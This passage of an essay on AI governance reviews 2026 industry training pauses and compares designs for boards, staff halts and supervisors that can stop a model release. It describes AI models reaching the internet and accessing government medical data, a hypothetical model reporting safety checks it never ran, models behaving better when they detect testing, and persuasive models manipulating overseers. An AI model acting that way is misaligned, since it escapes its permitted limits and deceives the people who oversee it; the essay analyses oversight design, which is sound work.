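Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide to handling future safety concerns. Axios reports that Toner takes pacing to mean developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Her view fits the evidence from 2026 better than a fixed delay does. Two weeks were enough for OpenAI to improve its monitoring in August, but events in September showed that they were not enough to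 secure its training environment.

Under her approach, someone still has to decide when the standard has been met. At both companies the developer decides, and it is also losing time to its rivals. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from inside a company. The difficulty of verifying alignment would remain even if every competitor stopped at once.

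Steven Adler objects to "ad hoc decisions" because, if a halt depends on the executives' mood after an embarrassing incident, neither staff nor outsiders can predict whether the same evidence will lead to another. Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly followed a published threshold. Most of the other halts came after an incident or a bad set of results, and the company decided afterwards how serious the problem was. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, made a similar point to Nolan's readers, asking the companies to act "proactively" next time.

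In early September, Adler also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. By the end of the month, OpenAI had paused training again after a research model reached the internet. The criticism looks sound, but written rules would only partly answer it, because a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February.

Jackson goes further in *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy. He credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. His reasons include OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its models and its apparent weeks-long delay in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He adds that even if OpenAI behaved well, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta would have strong incentives to release their own models while it waited.

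He also considers the suspicion that OpenAI announced the cancellation to make its technology seem powerful. He grants that alarming talk has helped AI companies in the past, but notes that investors had begun to react badly to it. Cancelling a major release the day before a developer conference hurts a company enough to make a pure publicity stunt unlikely. OpenAI was therefore probably sincere, though this does not show that its decision was correct.

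Every 2026 halt depended on executives who could have decided otherwise and did not have to explain how they chose, which is a persuasive reason not to leave the decision to companies. But the US government would not necessarily have ordered more halts. In the week of OpenAI's second training pause, President Donald Trump agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to AsiaOne. At that time, a rule giving the White House the final decision might have produced fewer halts than the companies chose.

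## Proposed designs for a body that can stop a model

In 2022 the outside AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway within three weeks, and paused the project only after most of the board resigned. The board's vote count is public, but nothing is public about how OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their 2026 halts.

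### Axon's armed drones

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to give advice, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The company picked the first members and paid each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, and other employees joined the discussions. The company also promised to involve the board early in developing new products. The arrangement worked for a time, and the board's advice led Axon to keep facial recognition off its body cameras.

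Axon told the board about the drone in 2021. Nine former members describe what followed in *Axon's Project ION*, a report by Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023). The board spent more than a year on the question. It first designed the safest trial it could, limited to situations in which an officer might otherwise use a gun, and then voted on whether that trial should go ahead. Because the board had already settled the conditions, nobody had to vote yes while meaning "yes, if", as some FDA advisers had done.

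In May 2022, the members voted eight to four against the trial. The majority doubted that police forces would keep to the safeguards. The four who supported the trial thought the safeguards were good enough to justify it in a country where police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in a year.

On 2 June, just after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing the drones to stop school shootings. The board had never evaluated that use. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon acknowledged in the announcement, which Police Magazine reprinted, that most of the board had advised against proceeding.

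Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of its supporters must have resigned too. One likely reason, given in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), is that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult the board.

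The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had not done, but members can resign only once. By September 2022 Axon had a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives. The Markup found that a year later the company had no armed drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. The pause did not bind other companies. According to EFF, a digital rights group, another company planned in 2026 to test drones that can crash into a gunman or shoot irritants, using schools in Georgia and Florida as the test sites.

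Giving the board a binding vote would not have been enough. According to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, Smith said that if the board had governing rights, he would need members with "a stronger balance of pro-public safety views", and he pointed out that the former police chiefs on it had supported the drone. The more power a committee has, the more a chief executive cares who sits on it, so a design has to settle appointments and powers together. It also has to stop a company from avoiding a vote by changing its proposal. Axon's board rejected a narrow trial, and the company then announced a much broader use. An AI company could do the same by relabelling a model or offering it to different customers, unless a vote against one release also blocks any wider one.

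### Three written designs

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list options without recommending one, because they think the best choice depends on the company. A board inside the company gets information more easily, but management can disband it. A separate legal entity can make binding decisions under a contract, although the company could break the contract and pay the penalty. The contract may also let the company's directors overrule the board, for example by the same majority the board reached.

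One design choice is whether stopping a model requires a majority of all board members or only of those present. Suppose a board has ten members and seven attend. A majority of all members is six votes, and a majority of those present is four. If each member is right 80% of the time and judges independently, the board fails to stop 42.3% of misaligned models under the first rule and 3.3% under the second. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. That bias would favour release if models are released unless the board objects.

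They would also allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of how the member voted.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards in case the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run immediately. A senior colleague on duty would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to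 the project's board a few hours later.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts with legal authority from Congress. It would decide minor, reversible matters by simple majority and more consequential ones, such as restarting training after a pause, by supermajority. Before a restart, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the supermajority. The two American nuclear safety bodies she takes as models have up to five members each, and a two-thirds rule on a five-member board would require four votes.

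Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that committees let everyone avoid responsibility, so they want every consequential decision to have a named owner who can later explain it. They also want an outside supervisory team that works within the company and has an employee's access but does not depend on the company for money. One person on that team could stop any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers. The power to stop actions would come later, through a contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed, and eventually through law.

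### An engineer's report two weeks before release

Suppose an engineer finds that a model due for release in two weeks has, in three cases, reported running safety checks that it never ran. The table shows what she and others could do under each design. The first column assumes one combination of Schuett and colleagues' options, and the second takes Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, which are for training, and applies them to a release.

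| | Ethics board with binding votes | Centralised project | Named owner and outside supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt the release | The board | The engineer | The decision owner or the supervisor |
| How many must agree | Four, if seven of ten members attend | One at first, then senior staff | One |
| Who hears the developer | The board, at a special meeting | Compliance and risk teams, then the board | A named manager, then the directors, then an independent body |
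| What lets work resume | A new vote, or the directors overrule the board | A safety case and a board supermajority | The stop lapses, an appeal succeeds, or someone overrides it on the record |

With the ethics board, the engineer has to reach a member and the board has to meet in time, because she cannot halt anything herself. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board with binding powers when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Its rules require eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but usually only two days for a remote one. If the engineer's board needed eight weeks' notice, it would meet six weeks after the release. If the company alone could call special meetings, it could keep the board from acting in time by not calling one.

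In the centralised project, the engineer can act first and explain afterwards. Even if she kept quiet, the release would probably need a supermajority, because Hastings-Woodhouse requires one at each major step, including before anyone gives the model new access or permissions. But two of Hastings-Woodhouse's rules conflict. One lets work restart after the first hour unless senior staff approve the halt, while the other keeps work stopped until there is a safety case and a supermajority votes to restart. A project could let the compliance team cancel obviously mistaken halts within the hour and apply the full procedure to all others, but it would have to define an obvious mistake narrowly.

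Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' design, the engineer would put her warning in writing, and the decision owner would have to answer it before the release. The public summary would leave out her name. If the owner dismissed the warning, the supervisor could take it to a named manager, then to the company's directors and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If each step took a week, the warning would reach the independent body at the end of the third week, after the release, so the supervisor would need to use a short emergency stop in the meantime.

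Only the independent body could extend the emergency stop. Yet Rosenbacke and colleagues' outline gives the five-to-seven-member body no power to stop anything and no role in examining models. It would only judge whether companies had properly explained who holds control. Unless the body also had technical staff and the authority to extend the emergency stop, it could expire before anyone had settled whether the model was safe.

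All three designs also need a standard for resuming that fits the fault. Engineers could compare the model's reports with logs of what it did on 1,000 new tasks. If they found no misstatements, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of misstatements on such tasks was below 0.3%. The committee should decide beforehand whether 0.3% is low enough. The result would be weak evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested and behaved better because of it.

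### Making a halt easier than a restart

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting one person stop work but requiring a supermajority to restart it. A short halt is easy to reverse, and the person who first notices a danger may be junior and have only minutes to act. A board considering a restart, by contrast, has time to gather evidence.

Suppose five staff members examine a model and any of them can halt it. A separate board of five then decides whether to restart. As before, everyone is right 80% of the time, judges independently and follows their own evidence.

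| Rule for restarting | Misaligned models that go ahead | Safe models stopped for good | Safe models only delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restart possible | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0% |
| All five board members must agree | 0.06% | 45.2% | 22.0% |
| Four must agree | 0.7% | 17.7% | 49.6% |
| Three must agree | 5.8% | 3.9% | 63.3% |

The restart threshold largely determines how many misaligned models get through. Letting anyone call a halt means the board hears about nearly all of them, but if three votes are enough to restart, the committee catches no more of them than an ordinary majority would. Requiring four votes catches most of the models that a three-vote threshold misses. The company must then accept brief delays to about half of its safe models and longer stops for about one in six. Requiring all five votes might work less well than the table suggests, because some members would suppress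 their doubts, as volunteers did in the jury experiments.

The most obvious objection is that large companies would halt work constantly. If 200 employees could each halt a run, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so by mistake in any week, there would be an 18% chance of at least one needless halt every week, or about ten a year. The company would lose about ten hours a year if colleagues cleared each mistake within an hour, but three weeks if each had to wait two days for a board meeting. A company that makes halting easy therefore needs a quick way to clear false alarms.

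Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Mistaken halts are likely to be more common and take longer to resolve with an AI model than on a production line. A factory worker can often point to a faulty part, but an engineer who sees a model give a false report may not know whether it is deception or an ordinary error.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could also abuse the power by halting work under the guise of safety. Staff could instead request a pause, which a compliance team would quickly review. She prefers an immediate halt because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours, though she calls the most extreme version of that possibility speculative. Requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit how long each halt lasts, but not how many halts one person could call. A company could require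 new evidence or a second colleague's support before anyone halted the same work again over the same concern, which would still give an honest objector one hearing. Punishing people for mistaken halts would be a worse remedy, because it would also deter those who were right but unsure.

Developers can also keep bringing a safety case back until the board accepts it. If each hearing were independent, a misaligned model would have a 25.8% chance of winning a simple majority at least once in five attempts, or 3.3% if four votes were required. A real board would remember its earlier decisions, so the actual risk is lower, but it rises if the company can replace members between hearings. The requirement for new evidence should therefore apply to restarts as well as halts.

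### A named person or a committee

Rosenbacke and colleagues reasonably object that committees let their members avoid responsibility. If seven people approve a release that goes wrong, each can say that the others agreed, and nobody has to explain why the group ignored a warning. A single owner could not avoid responsibility this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning that later proved serious. They would not hold a reasonable decision that turned out badly against the owner, because they judge decisions by the record, not the outcome.

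The case for a committee is that a majority vote lets its members' errors cancel out, although less so when the members all read the same report. A committee is also harder to bribe, intimidate or manipulate than one person. Resistance to manipulation could matter if the model itself is persuasive.

Personal responsibility can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that people with too much at stake choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A halt may well be the easiest decision to defend for an AI release, because a false halt leaves so little evidence of the error. An owner whose bonus depends on the release has the opposite incentive, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

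The proposals for a named owner and for a committee are closer than they seem. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose a named owner, list fifty older safeguards as inspiration, including juries and the rule that two officers must turn two keys to launch a nuclear weapon. Their owner would also have to record who supplied evidence and who objected. A committee can publish how each member voted, as the FDA's panels do, so that members are accountable for their own votes.

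A company could combine the two by letting the owner halt a model alone but not overrule a committee that votes to halt. If five committee members decide by majority, the owner is as accurate as each member, and all six judge independently, adding the owner would cut missed halts from 5.8% to 1.2% but raise false halts from 5.8% to 24.6%. If the owner could overrule the committee in either direction and ignored its vote, both error rates would be 20%, the same as for an owner acting alone. The combination is useful mainly when a missed halt is much worse than a false one. It also gives the company a person to question afterwards, whichever way the decision went.

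### Who pays the supervisor

A supervisor who depends on one company for her salary has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. They propose that all participating laboratories pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the supervisors. No company could then cut its supervisor's salary after a halt.

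Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that no contributor supply more than 20% of the independent body's funding, which means it needs at least five contributors. With exactly five equal contributors, any one of them could put the body over its limit by leaving, because the other four would then each supply 25%. To make that threat less immediate, they propose collecting two years' funding in advance and seeking money from large investors as well as AI companies. Meta already funds its Oversight Board several years ahead through a trust. The board's budget is $20 million a year, according to Schuett and colleagues.

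Pooled funding protects a supervisor from pressure by one company better than from pressure by the whole industry. If every contributor wanted looser rules, they could all threaten to withdraw. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the supervisor would then depend more on the government that set the levy.

Secure funding does not ensure that a supervisor will act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record and review their decisions not to intervene. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, though the Swiss case supports it independently.

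### Who would vote under the 2026 proposals

Recent proposals from AI companies describe when development should stop in more detail than who should decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is now testing. He also wants mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape regulation to their own advantage.

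OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI left open both the first limit and what a developer must do to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). As reported, the proposal also doesn't specify who would judge the evidence or how many of them would have to agree.

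In September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A single secretary appointed by the president normally heads such a department, so unless the bill set up a separate commission, the secretary and department officials would probably make decisions about particular models without a vote.

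The political theorist Hélène Landemore comes closest to specifying who would vote. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would be poorly suited to judging the engineer's report, because most members could not tell a deceptive model from a faulty test and they could not be convened within two weeks. It is better suited to deciding how many needless halts people should accept to prevent one missed halt. Every threshold depends on that ratio, and AI specialists have no more right than anyone else to set it.
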